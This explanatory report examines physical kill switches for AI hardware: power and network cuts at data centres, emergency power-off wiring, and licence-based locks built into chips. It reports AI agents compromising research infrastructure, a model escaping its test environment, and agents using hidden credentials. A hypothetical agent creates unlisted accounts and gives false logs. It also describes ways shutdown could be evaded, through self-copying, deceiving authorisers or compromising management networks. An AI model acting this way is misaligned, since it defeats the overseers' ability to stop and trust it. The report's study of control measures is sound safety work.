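# Physical kill switches for AI hardware and how reliable they are

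## What a physical kill switch is and why one is wanted for AI hardware

A physical kill switch is a device or arrangement that stops hardware by physical means, whatever the software running on it does. Factories have long had them. When a worker hits a red button, a contact opens and cuts the current to the motors. For the computers that train and run AI models, people have proposed switches that would cut a data centre's network cables or electricity, or lock or destroy its chips. Hall's September 2026 article, *What even is an AI kill switch?*, quotes Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, who calls the AI version "more of an aspiration than a reality".

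Nobody appears to have published an operating record of a physical kill switch on AI hardware. Judgements of how well one would work therefore rely on fields that have used similar devices for longer: nuclear weapons, reactors, rockets, ordinary data centres, and high-containment laboratories for dangerous pathogens.

In policy debates, the phrase "AI kill switch" usually covers much more than physical switches. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a briefing from a Georgetown University policy centre, uses it for any system that lets an organisation rapidly shut down processes it believes are contributing to harm. Such systems can operate anywhere from the power supply of a single chip to the software and communications through which a model acts. Most of the "AI kill switches" in the news in 2026 were software.

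### Software stops, closed accounts and obedient models

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes one example of a software stop, a system the company announced in November 2026 for its own research machines. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the steps. A researcher's job registers with a central service and receives an ID tied to an approved safety case. Each time the job wants output from a model, it sends that ID to the inference engine (the program that runs the model on the chips), which checks with the central service before answering. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system has the ID marked as stopped, and the engine refuses the next request. The stop takes up to 35 seconds because the engines cache permissions to cope with the volume of traffic.

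The model's output stops, but the job's own code keeps running, the chips stay powered and the network stays up. This is a sensible design for stopping one experiment among thousands, but it depends on the engine checking whether to stop and acting on the result, so it would offer little protection against an intruder inside the engine. OpenAI's emergency stop of 20 July 2026 was also of this kind. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, the company had found that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had compromised its research infrastructure, so it shut down the container service it used for training, then brought it back with restrictions.

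Revoking a user's access does even less. It stops a person who is misusing a model but leaves the model running for everyone else. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, lists it separately from stopping a model's output and from shutting the system down. Revoking access also works poorly against an agent that has its own accounts. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) note in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, that agents have already acquired and used credentials unknown to their operators.

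Developers can also train a model to stop when told to, and if the training works, no other switch is needed. Advocates of a physical switch want it in case the training has failed, perhaps without anyone noticing, and the model might not comply.

Some products only partly meet the definition of a physical kill switch. Sentry, which the chipmaker Nvidia launched in September 2026, monitors AI agents from a separate chip. NVIDIA (2026) says that Sentry contains threats "from an isolated hardware security layer in milliseconds". This physical separation is an improvement over a stop command on the agent's own machine. However, Sentry quarantines the agent and leaves the hardware running, and it relies on software on the separate chip to recognise the threat.

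### What there is to switch off

AI accelerators are chips built for the calculations used to train and run AI models. Each server holds several accelerators, and the servers are mounted in racks. *OpenAI Lays Out The Principles Of Global-Scale Computing*, The Next Platform's article on a talk by OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, reports that current rack-scale systems draw well over 100 kilowatts each, with 600 kilowatts and even a megawatt in prospect. At that power density, they need liquid cooling piped directly to the chips. Networks connect the accelerators within a rack, the racks to one another, and the building to the outside world.

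A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are stored as a large file. To run the model, a server loads the file from storage into the accelerators' memory. Cutting the power empties that memory but leaves the file on the disk, so a power switch stops a model from running without deleting it. Often people want the model kept. Under the House bill, for example, a company that receives a shutdown order would have to preserve the weights.

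A file can also be copied, and a switch in one building does nothing to a copy in another. This limits every device discussed here, however well built. The problem is worse than the size of AI data centres suggests. Colgan and colleagues point out that serving a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and harder to see than the sites that could have produced it. Their analysis covers only agents that cannot quickly set themselves up elsewhere. If an agent can move to new machines faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown, they think the shutdown is unlikely to work.

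Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, makes the same distinction. He told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", since someone could unplug a cable, while doing the same worldwide is "an almost impossible thing to do". He also thinks local action could have been enough for the incidents seen so far. A physical switch is therefore most useful while the model is still in one known place.

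### Four things a switch can do

A hypothetical data centre at the edge of a town has 200 racks with 72 accelerators in each, or 14,400 in total. Each rack draws 120 kilowatts, so together they draw 24 megawatts. Two fibre cables connect the site to the internet, and batteries and diesel generators back up the grid supply. One company's AI agents run on half the racks. Other tenants rent the rest, including a hospital group that keeps its patient records there. One night, the agents start breaking into computers elsewhere.

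Staff could isolate the machines by cutting their outside connections, though the machines may keep running. The agents can still compute, but they can no longer reach their targets or send out copies of the weights, and everything in memory stays there for investigators. Isolation does not reverse what the agents have already sent out. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example of a payment instruction, which stopping the agent may not cancel once it has reached another system. The same article cites August 2026 guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that emergency controls may need to cut the links between agents and the infrastructure running their models. In the imagined data centre, the program directing an agent might be in a different city from the accelerators running its model, and staff would want to cut that link too.

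Cutting the power stops the computing and erases anything held only in memory, so a training run has to resume from its last saved state. Disconnecting the site from the grid is not enough, because its batteries and generators are there to keep it running when grid power is lost.

Disablement makes the hardware unusable without blowing it up or burning it, either reversibly or until someone rebuilds it. A chip that works only with a valid code would be one form. Disablement is attractive because a locked chip stays locked when it is moved to another site, whereas an accelerator that has only lost power works again as soon as someone plugs it in there.

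Destroying accelerators permanently disables them. However, destruction also eliminates the evidence, and it doesn't erase the model weights unless the storage is destroyed too.

For this one site, the comparison looks roughly like this:

| Action | Speed after the decision | Way back | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate | Seconds to minutes | Reconnect the cables | Small if staff cut off only the agents' racks; every tenant goes offline if they pull both fibres |
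| Cut power | Near-instant for a rack; slower for the site, because of the backup supply | A restart, perhaps of many hours; unsaved work is lost | Small for a rack; for the site, the hospital loses its records system |
| Disable | As fast as the lock's design allows | Unlock, or rebuild | Confined to the locked chips, if the lock can tell them apart |
| Destroy | Depends on the method and the number of chips | None; the owner buys new ones | Possible danger to staff and neighbours |

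The share of a site that an action affects matters about as much as the type of action. Feldgoise and colleagues note that disconnecting power to one chip is very different from disconnecting a whole data centre, and that a broader cut may do more collateral damage. They say whoever gives the order should look for the least disruptive measure that will halt the incident.

Colgan and colleagues rank cutting electricity last of six responses, after monitoring, revoking credentials, shutting down the model, shutting down the facility and forcing network providers to disconnect it. They call it the least precise and the costliest. That is true for a government that can only cut the grid connection from outside, but a technician inside the facility can cut power to one rack quite precisely and at little cost. Their ranking does not include disabling or destroying hardware.

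### A signal to act, or a signal to carry on

Switches also differ in what they do when no signal arrives. Some do nothing until they get one. The emergency handle in a railway carriage, for example, works only if somebody notices the trouble and pulls it. Others, called dead man's switches, act when a regular signal stops arriving. On many trains the driver has to keep a pedal pressed down, and if he collapses and his foot comes off, the power shuts off and the brakes come on.

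Engineers call a system fail-safe when a fault or a loss of power leaves it in its safer state. For example, a train's brakes can be designed to come on whenever the signal from the switch is missing. If the wire between them snaps, the train stops at once and somebody comes to mend it. If the brakes instead need a signal to come on, a snapped wire leaves the switch unable to apply them, and nobody may find out until there is an emergency.

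Nitzberg's proposal for AI chips, as he described it to Hall, works like the pedal. Each data-centre chip would operate only if it received a message from the authorities every minute. OpenAI gave its software stop a similar default. In *Stopped in 35 secs*, Raj (2026) describes it as "fail-closed", meaning that the engines deny all requests if the central service becomes unavailable.

Such a default can cause a false trigger, in which a switch acts when there is no emergency. If the imagined data centre used Nitzberg's chips and a digger cut both fibre cables, 14,400 accelerators would stop within about a minute, although nothing was wrong with any model. A dead man's switch can also have the opposite fault, failure on demand, in which it does not act when someone needs it. Near Waterfall, south of Sydney, a train driver had a fatal heart attack in 2003, the weight of his slumped body held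 the pedal down, and the train crashed. The pressed pedal had shown only that something heavy was resting on it. Many railways now add a vigilance device, which makes the driver respond to a sound every so often. Similarly, a keep-alive message from an automatic server would show that the server was working, but not whether a responsible person still wanted the chips to run.

The safer state is also less obvious for a data centre than for a train. A stationary train is nearly always safer than a runaway one. Switching off the accelerators is safer if the agents on them are attacking other computers, but much less safe if a hospital depends on the same building. To address this concern, the House bill would have the Secretary of Homeland Security weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and consider moving operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model.

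### Who is asking for one

At the AI Infra Summit in Santa Clara in September 2025, Ho said that safety work today is mostly in software and "assumes that you can pull the plug on the hardware." He did not claim that this assumption is false, but said that "the models are really devious" and that, as a hardware engineer, he wanted to make sure. According to The Next Platform, he proposed real-time kill switches in the orchestration fabric of AI clusters, the layer that coordinates work across many machines. He also wanted sensors in the silicon to detect abnormal patterns of computing and memory use, and protected areas of the chip to enforce safety policies. TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* gives much the same list. Neither account includes a design, so it is unclear whether the kill switches would be physical or software.

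*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes an "Off Switch" far larger than a physical kill switch. It is the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that a legitimate authority would need to halt dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide, for decades if necessary. The paper comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers human extinction a likely result of the present course. Barnett and Scher want governments to build the Off Switch before anyone agrees to use it, so that a halt is possible if they decide on one. They argue that even people who doubt the extinction risk should want it as protection against terrorism and the spread of dangerous capabilities. It would have different levels for halting different kinds of AI activity for different lengths of time.

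A switch in a data centre would be one part of that. Barnett and Scher see hardware as an appealing point of control because advanced training needs many specialised chips, large numbers of chips are detectable, and the supply chain is concentrated. They concede that better algorithms may reduce the hardware a dangerous system needs. Several of their open questions concern reliability. They ask whether a given data centre has more than one independent way to be shut off, how to balance potentially costly false alarms against missed emergencies, and whether a misaligned AI could turn the Off Switch against other AI systems.

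Lawmakers were already drafting an AI kill switch bill when the incidents of summer 2026 became public. The draft of the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, is dated 13 July 2026. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* recounts that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it ten days later, two days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped its test environment and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The bill calls for a "technical capability" to shut systems down but does not specify whether any part of it should be physical.

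Most doubts about kill switches concern the people who would have to use them. Vermeer told Hall that companies lack the incentive to use a kill switch, even where one is trivial to build, because shutting a system down costs them money and helps their competitors. Colgan and colleagues worry that a capable AI system could persuade, deceive or coerce the people who would otherwise order the shutdown, or feed them false monitoring data so they see no reason to. Ho's switch would deal with a model that interferes with software, but somebody would still have to decide to press it, unless its designers made shutdown the default, as with the pedal, and accepted the false triggers.

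## Cutting power and network connections at a data centre

Someone who wants to stop the machines in a data centre can cut their power or network connections at many points, from the high-voltage line outside to the cable behind a single server. The choice of point matters because engineers design data centres to keep running when the grid fails, and the equipment reacts to a deliberate cut the same way it reacts to an outage caused by a storm.

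### From the grid to the chip

Power reaches a large site at high voltage, and transformers at a substation step it down. It then passes through switchgear (cabinets of heavy switches and circuit breakers), which routes power around the site and connects the diesel generators if the grid supply fails. The switchgear feeds the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which takes over the load as soon as the incoming voltage drops. Cables run from the UPS to the racks, where power supplies convert the current to the low voltage that accelerators use. A separate branch feeds the cooling pumps and chillers.

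The *Incident Review* from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes three designs of uninterruptible power supply (UPS). A centralised UPS uses a bank of batteries to power 2 to 5 megawatts of equipment. A decentralised UPS spreads the batteries over many rack-mounted units of 3 to 4 kilowatts each. A rotary UPS keeps a flywheel spinning, and the flywheel's momentum drives a generator until a diesel engine has started. In all three, the stored energy needs to last only until backup generation takes over.

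Anyone planning a kill switch has to know where the backup energy is stored. Opening a breaker upstream of the batteries doesn't stop the computers, and if the batteries are in the rack, even cutting the cable to the rack may not stop the computers in it at once.

| Where someone makes the cut | What stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Utility's breaker at the substation | The grid supply | The whole site, on batteries and then generators |
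| Grid input at the site's switchgear | The grid supply | The whole site, unless staff also block the generators |
| Generators, with the grid already off | The backup supply | The computers, until the batteries run down |
| Output of a central UPS | The racks it feeds, at once | Racks on other UPSs |
| Feed to one rack | That rack, unless it has its own batteries | Every other rack |
| One server | Its accelerators | The rest of the rack |
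| Cooling | Nothing at first | The racks, until heat makes the chips slow down or shut off |

Cutting the cooling is a bad way to shut down the computers in a data centre. They keep running for a while, nobody can control which fail first, and the heat may damage them.

In the imagined data centre of 200 racks, where one company's agents occupy 100, the best place to cut power is at the rack feeds. Staff would switch off 100 of them, stopping 12 megawatts of computing while the hospital group's servers kept running. This takes more work than the phrase "pull the plug" suggests. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) likewise notes that companies can turn off individual servers, but that a powerful AI system runs across many machines and has no single plug.

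### When Virginia's data centres left the grid

In their Brown University paper, Colgan and colleagues mention two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost grid power. Northern Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centres, has had at least three large events of this kind since 2024. These events are the best available evidence of what would happen if a utility cut off power to an AI site.

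On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Automatic equipment at each end of the line tried three times to reconnect it, which produced six short circuits in 82 seconds. According to NERC, each lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds, and the voltage nearby fell to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal. About 1,500 megawatts of load, all of it from data centres, dropped off the grid. *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025) counts about 60 separate points where load dropped, by 2 to 85 megawatts each.

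The data centres' own controls disconnected this load, not the utility's equipment. Some of these controls count voltage dips and, typically after three in a minute, switch the site to backup power until a person switches it back. About 1,260 megawatts of load left the grid at the third dip and stayed off it for hours.

*A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt and Hiller, 2026) reports that roughly 40 data centres switched to backup power at once on 17 February 2025, when a high-voltage line malfunctioned. PJM, which operates the grid across much of the eastern United States, puts the lost load at about 1,500 megawatts. NERC's chief engineer, Mark Lauby, put it at 1,800 megawatts, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*.

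The largest event so far came on 22 July 2026, when a conductor pulled loose from its fitting on another 230-kilovolt line. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, reports that about 3,800 megawatts of load moved to backup power. The load left the grid in two waves about a minute apart, the second because losing the first had pushed the grid's voltage too high. Data centre operators moved the load back to the grid within 30 minutes.

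There was probably little disruption inside the buildings. Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, describes the usual sequence in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*: a switch operates in a fraction of a cycle, the UPS starts drawing on its batteries, the generators get a signal to start, and the facility "keeps computing without dropping a transaction". PJM and NERC measured load leaving the grid, not whether servers stayed up, so some sites may have lost a few racks. Still, the transfer clearly works on a large scale, and a UPS responds the same way whether a line breaks or a government orders the power cut. The events are weaker evidence of how long data centres can run on their own, because none had to do so for days.

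The grid could probably absorb the sudden loss of a single campus, even one of a gigawatt. After the sudden loss of load in July 2026, the frequency rose from 60 to 60.092 hertz, and PJM brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, without significant harm to reliability. But the second wave suggests that cutting off one very large site could push its neighbours onto their generators. A utility that opens its breakers also can't assume the line is dead. Dominion, the local utility, preliminarily found that one data centre had fed current back into the fault.

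### How long a site can run alone

A site that draws 100 megawatts and stores enough diesel to run at full load for 48 hours can still use 4,800 megawatt-hours after the utility disconnects it. Batteries that can carry the full load for five minutes add only about 8 megawatt-hours. Both durations are assumptions, and real sites differ, but how long the site can keep running depends almost entirely on its fuel. If staff turn off half the load, the fuel lasts nearly twice as long, and deliveries extend it further.

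Two days is far too long for an emergency stop, because an agent that is breaking into other companies' computers could do most of its damage in the first hours. OpenAI's software stop, by comparison, takes up to 35 seconds. A grid cut might still help in a long standoff with an operator who refuses to shut down, because it limits how long the data centre can keep running.

American officials already rely on data centres to keep computing without grid power. Hale (2026) reports in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* that, during a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to use their backup generators and leave the grid's power for residents' air conditioning.

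Some AI sites also have their own gas-fired generation, so they may not depend on stored fuel. Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* describes dozens of temporary gas turbines powering the expansion of that company's site. A power plant is planned for the Abilene site of Stargate, another large AI project, according to NRDC's *The AI Boom Is Stressing the Grid*. If gas arrives by pipeline and the turbines can carry the whole load, disconnecting the site from the grid won't shut it down. To cut its power from outside, a government would need the gas supplier's help as well as the electric utility's.

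Training causes violent swings in power demand, which can damage on-site generators. In *AI data centres' volatile power demand strains equipment, threatens grids*, Malik reports broken cranks on small gas engines and cracks in the turbines at Colossus, the AI site in Memphis. One of Malik's sources said that batteries now smooth the swings there. A site with its own generators may well lose power unexpectedly, but nobody can rely on such a failure to stop it at a particular moment. The added batteries must also be disconnected to cut the power.

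### The emergency power-off button

Many computer rooms have an emergency power-off, a button near the exit that cuts the electricity to all the equipment in the room. It exists mainly to protect people. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) that kept the equipment live could kill a firefighter using a hose or someone pulling a colleague away from a cabinet, so the button has to open the breakers that feed the room and also stop the UPS from supplying it. Designers often make the button shut off the room's ventilation too, so that the fans don't spread smoke.

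Whether an emergency power-off button is fail-safe depends on its wiring. In a common arrangement called a shunt trip, pressing the button sends current to a coil that opens the breaker, so the button won't work if the wire breaks. An undervoltage release instead uses a coil that needs a steady current to keep the breaker closed, so a broken wire cuts the power just as pressing the button does. An owner who loses money with every outage has reason to prefer the shunt trip, while someone worried about dangerous AI might choose the undervoltage release and accept the false triggers.

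The emergency power-off button is the closest thing to a physical kill switch that an ordinary data centre already has. In its simplest form it contains no software, so an AI agent that had taken over every server in the room couldn't stop it from working. It cuts power downstream of the grid and the generators, so the cut takes effect immediately. However, somebody has to be in the building and willing to press it.

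It is also blunt. Suppose the imagined data centre has four halls, each with 50 racks and its own button. One press stops 3,600 accelerators and 6 megawatts of computing. If the agents' 100 racks fill two halls, two presses stop them all without affecting the hospital. But if the racks are scattered through all four halls, stopping every agent also stops every tenant. A company could avoid this cheaply by deciding before installation to keep its riskiest work in separate halls.

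### Outside fibre, internal links and the management network

Network connections also come in layers. The outermost are the fibre cables that leave the building. Pulling them cuts the agents off from the outside, unless someone has overlooked a path, such as a tenant's private line or a wireless link. Colgan and colleagues consider this the main difficulty with ordering a disconnection from outside. Authorities would have to reach many private companies, including the carriers and the exchanges where networks meet, and a single missed path would be a problem. The site's own staff are better placed, if they keep an accurate record of every cable that enters the building.

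Feldgoise and colleagues point out that a network cut can temporarily block a single internet address or disconnect many at once. Blocking one address may be enough to stop a person misusing a model from a known computer. But the block is only a rule in a router's software, so if an intruder has reached the router, it protects less than unplugging a cable does.

Inside the building, other cables connect the racks to one another and to the storage that holds the model weights. Cutting the links between racks halts a training run, because its accelerators must constantly exchange results. It may not halt a model already in use, because a rack that holds the whole model can keep running without the others. Cutting the links to storage prevents servers from loading new copies of the model, but copies already in memory keep running.

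Large sites usually also have a separate management network. A small controller in each server, with its own network port, lets staff check the machine and turn it on or off remotely. The controller keeps running on standby power when the server is off, so someone in another city can restart a crashed machine.

A remote shutdown needs the management network. If staff start by pulling every cable, they can't send the command to power down and somebody has to walk to the racks, but leaving the management network up leaves a path into every machine. In the imagined data centre, the sensible order would be to cut the outside fibres first, so the agents can't send anything out, then power down the agents' racks over the management network from inside the building, and disconnect that network last. This plan fails if the agents have already got into the management network. Colgan and colleagues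 warn more generally that an agent might compromise the computer systems that would carry a shutdown order. A breaker that a technician can open by hand is therefore a good backup.

### Who can reach which switch

Colgan and colleagues set out their six responses as a ladder, with the people who would act on each rung and a likely reason for failure:

| Rung | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
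| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer or deployer | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect voluntarily from the network; revoke credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The agent has accounts that no human knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
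| 5. Force a network disconnection | Network providers, exchanges, the site's landlord | Someone misses a path, or the legal authority proves inadequate |
| 6. Disconnect from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent is using computers abroad |

To show how events might reach the top of the ladder, they imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a model, adapts it into an agent for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data centre. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates unlisted accounts for itself, so revoking credentials doesn't stop it. The model's original developer can't shut it down either, having no control over the adapted agent or its hardware. Meanwhile the agent gives the firm false logs.

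This is a fair example of when a physical switch would be worth having, since the machines are in a known building and the software controls have failed. It also shows that the ladder is ordered more by who acts than by the kind of switch. If the operator of the shared data centre cuts power to the firm's racks, that belongs on the fourth rung. The sixth rung is for an outsider whom the operator won't or can't help. This is one reason Colgan and colleagues call grid disconnection "at best a weak backstop". Their other reasons are mostly legal, and Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) describes the whole problem as primarily legal.

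Feldgoise and colleagues ask who has technical control of the switch at each level where one could act, from chips to software, because it may not be the company that built the model. An electrician employed by the landlord may control the power to a rack without knowing what is in it. Whoever orders a shutdown would have to find out where the incident is coming from, identify who owns the right switch, know how to contact that owner, and be able to verify afterwards that the switch worked.

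Some of that information may soon exist in the United States for another reason. After the Virginia incidents, federal regulators ordered NERC to write standards for large computing sites, and its draft rules would register the sites' owners and operators. Wharton gives the threshold as 50 megawatts, while Savalia cites a draft that starts at 20. The imagined 24-megawatt data centre would be registered only under the lower threshold, which would suit a kill switch better because it would cover more of the small sites that can run a dangerous model.

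### A remote cut-off built for another purpose

Texas already has a law on remotely disconnecting large electricity users, Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025. Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* says it lets the state's grid operator, ERCOT, disconnect data centres and other large users when the grid is under extreme stress. Data Center Frontier's *Texas Senate Bill 6* reports that some in the industry call it the "Kill Switch Bill", but the law has nothing to do with dangerous software.

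A Texas law requires non-critical users that connect to the high-voltage grid after 31 December 2025 to accept power cuts and install equipment for remote disconnection, according to Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*. Utility Dive reports that the law also sets up a voluntary scheme in which users of 75 megawatts or more can reduce their demand or switch to backup generators when the utility asks. If a data centre connects to an existing power plant, the connection must include a cut-off controlled by ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

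The law sets a precedent for AI because it makes a remote cut-off a condition of connecting to the grid, when the equipment is cheapest to install. However, it does not cover existing sites, and Data Center Frontier says that operators get 24 hours' notice. That is reasonable before a forecast electricity shortage but far too slow to stop an AI agent that is already attacking something.

The larger difficulty is that a data centre could comply with the law while keeping its AI hardware running. The Texas Legislature's *C.S.S.B. No. 6*, a House committee's version of the bill, gave a large user the choice of running its backup generators or reducing its load, and Data Center Frontier describes the law's emergency powers in much the same way. Either choice helps a grid that is short of power, but switching to diesel would leave every accelerator running. To stop the accelerators, a remote cut-off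 would have to interrupt power downstream of the generators and batteries, near the point where the emergency power-off button does.

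## Off-switches built into AI chips

Unlike a power cut, a lock inside an accelerator would still work after someone moved the accelerator to another site. Nobody appears to have published a working prototype of such a lock for an AI chip, but engineers have worked out several designs on paper. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a particularly detailed one.

### How a chip would get permission to run

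Petrie proposes scattering thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each accelerator. Each block does a simple job that the chip can't do without, such as sending packets of data left or right according to their address, but works only while it has permission from an authoriser. The authoriser could be a national regulator or a group of countries that have signed an agreement.

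Every block keeps a count, called its usage allowance, which starts at zero when the chip powers on. The exchange then goes like this:

1. The block generates a long random number, called a nonce, to use only once.
2. The chip sends the nonce to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs the nonce with a secret key. The result is a licence.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit.
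5. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
6. The block subtracts one from the allowance for each operation it authorises. At zero, it stops doing its job, and the chip's calculations no longer work.

Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, but the public key is enough to check one, so the chip doesn't need to store a key that could be used to forge licences. The nonce prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. Petrie considers a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, where each block's licence is renewed twice a day for five years. They would use about 3.7 trillion licences (the paper's own total is ten times too high), and the chance that a new 128-bit nonce matches an earlier one is about 1 in 10^26.

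This counts as a physical kill switch because the software running on the chip can't grant itself permission. The design treats everything outside the block as untrusted, including whatever carries the messages. If an AI agent took over the whole server and blocked the messages, it would only cause its own shutdown. It would do better to deceive the authoriser, which nothing in the chip can prevent.

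Petrie makes the lock a dead man's switch because an "off" command can't reliably reach a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded from radio signals and disconnected from the internet. A stolen chip in a hidden data centre would never receive the command, but it would still stop by itself because it would receive no new licences.

The circuits would take up very little space. Checking a signature takes about 9,000 logic gates, or just under 40,000 transistors per block at four transistors per gate. Nvidia's H100 accelerator has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5 per cent of its area. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for protection against physical attacks. Even if each block were three times as big, the total would be only 1.5 per cent. Fitting thousands of blocks into the layout of a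 fast chip may be harder than finding the area, and Petrie concedes that this could complicate the design work.

### What 10,000 blocks do to reliability

To defeat Petrie's design, an attacker would have to get past most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them, whereas attackers usually need to find only one gap. A random fault that leaves one block permanently on hardly matters, because thousands of others will still stop the chip. Random faults are therefore very unlikely to keep the chip running when it should stop.

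One block that fails in the off position can cause a false trigger, stopping a chip that is authorised to run. If each block has a probability *p* of failing this way during the chip's life, and the faults are independent, the probability that a chip with 10,000 blocks has no such failure is (1 − *p*)^10,000. To keep false triggers to 1 per cent of chips, *p* must be about one in a million.

| Chance that a block fails off | Share of chips that stop wrongly |
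|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |

In the imagined data centre with 14,400 accelerators, 1 per cent is 144 dead chips.

A failure rate of one in a million is about what ordinary circuits already have to achieve. The 10,000 blocks contain only 1/200 of the H100's transistors. If the rest of the chip developed faults at the same rate per transistor, it would have about two faults in its lifetime, and chipmakers could hardly sell it without a lot of spare circuitry. Factory tests would also catch many bad blocks before sale.

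Designers could relax the requirement further by letting the chip keep working with a few dead blocks. If it could run without any 20 of its 10,000 blocks, the failure rate per block could rise to one in a thousand and only about 0.2 per cent of chips would shut down wrongly. This would help an attacker very little, because they would still have to get past most of the blocks.

The shakier assumption is that the blocks fail independently. A design mistake would be in every copy of the block and could leave them all stuck on or all stuck off, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Petrie proposes mixing designs on the same chip, using different signature methods, some blocks without a random-number generator and some without any cryptography.

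Using several off-switch designs on one chip helps much more with failure on demand than with false triggers. If somebody breaks one design, the others still lock the chip, but a bug that wrongly triggers any one design stops the chip whatever the others do. With three designs, each with a 1 per cent chance of such a bug, the chance that at least one has it is about 3 per cent. The bug would also affect every chip of that model, possibly on the same day. Petrie would manage this risk with the techniques chipmakers use for a chip's other circuits, which is reasonable, though a bug in most of those circuits doesn't lock the whole chip.

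### How long a licence should last

When the authoriser's computers go down, a longer licence keeps chips running for longer, but it also gives a revoked chip more time to run. Suppose a full allowance lasts one day at full speed, and each chip tops it up whenever half is gone. Every chip can then survive an outage of up to 12 hours, and a revoked chip can run for up to 24. With a week's allowance, the figures are three and a half days and seven days. With Nitzberg's one-minute message, they would be 30 seconds and one minute. Topping up more often helps a little, but chips can never be sure of surviving an outage longer than a revoked chip can run.

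Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a fallback. If a digger cut both fibres at the imagined data centre, its chips would probably keep working until the fibres were repaired. But such long licences also make the lock a poor emergency stop. Agents that were breaking into other companies' computers could continue for days after the authoriser refused to renew the chips' licences. Each licence covers a number of operations rather than a period of time, so agents running at half speed could continue for twice as long. The design suits stolen and smuggled chips much better, and Petrie calls direct physical control of data centres "the most straightforward governance method" where it is possible.

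An off-switch in the chips and a power cut work better together than either does alone. The power cut would remove the delay, because the allowance resets to zero when the chips power on. If staff at the imagined data centre switched off the agents' 100 racks, the 7,200 accelerators in them would stop at once. Even with the power restored, the accelerators would be unusable until the authoriser signed new licences.

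But the reset would also delay recovery from an accidental blackout. With 10,000 blocks in each of 14,400 chips, the site would need 144 million licences before it could resume work. An authoriser that could sign 100,000 a second would take 24 minutes. If a regional failure stopped a million accelerators, the same authoriser would take about 28 hours to license them all, and a hospital's computers might be among those waiting. The grid disturbances in Virginia would probably not have triggered a reset, because batteries kept the data centres running, but a power failure between the batteries and the chips would.

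Restarts also use up the memory in one of Petrie's alternative blocks, which counts its licences in bits that can be written only once. Petrie allows 2,000 bits for daily licences over five years. Daily renewal alone uses 1,826 of them, leaving room for about one extra restart every ten days.

People can't approve millions of licences by hand, so a server would have to sign them automatically. The chips would then run until a person told the server to stop.

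The chips also have to send out their nonces, which conflicts with keeping a company's most sensitive machines off the internet. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes of output, and accepts that owners may worry about someone hiding stolen data in it. With 10,000 blocks a chip and 128-bit nonces, the output would be 160 kilobytes per chip, or 2.3 gigabytes for the imagined data centre, at every renewal.

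### Firmware locks and sealed processors

A quicker option is to put the lock in firmware, the low-level software stored on a device to control how it works. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) proposed a firmware update that would make existing chips check for a licence. Petrie thought the update could be ready within a year for chips with three fairly common features: a check that new firmware is genuine, a block on returning to older versions, and secure memory that keeps its contents without power. Petrie called it a partial solution. The 2025 paper adds that a firmware lock could have a single point of failure that a sophisticated physical attack might exploit.

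*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes similarly modest claims for firmware. It proposes that a chip should disable itself if its licence has expired, or if it detects tampering or an unauthorised move. This is meant to supplement export controls by reducing the number of smuggled chips that work.

Firmware locks can slow a chip instead of switching it off completely. Ansari describes a scheme from a RAND report in which a chip with an expired licence falls back to 1 per cent of its normal performance. The report compares this with Intel On Demand, a commercial product that already unlocks processor features by licence. At 1 per cent, a large training run would be impractical, but a chip might still run a model slowly, which could be enough for an agent that doesn't need to work quickly.

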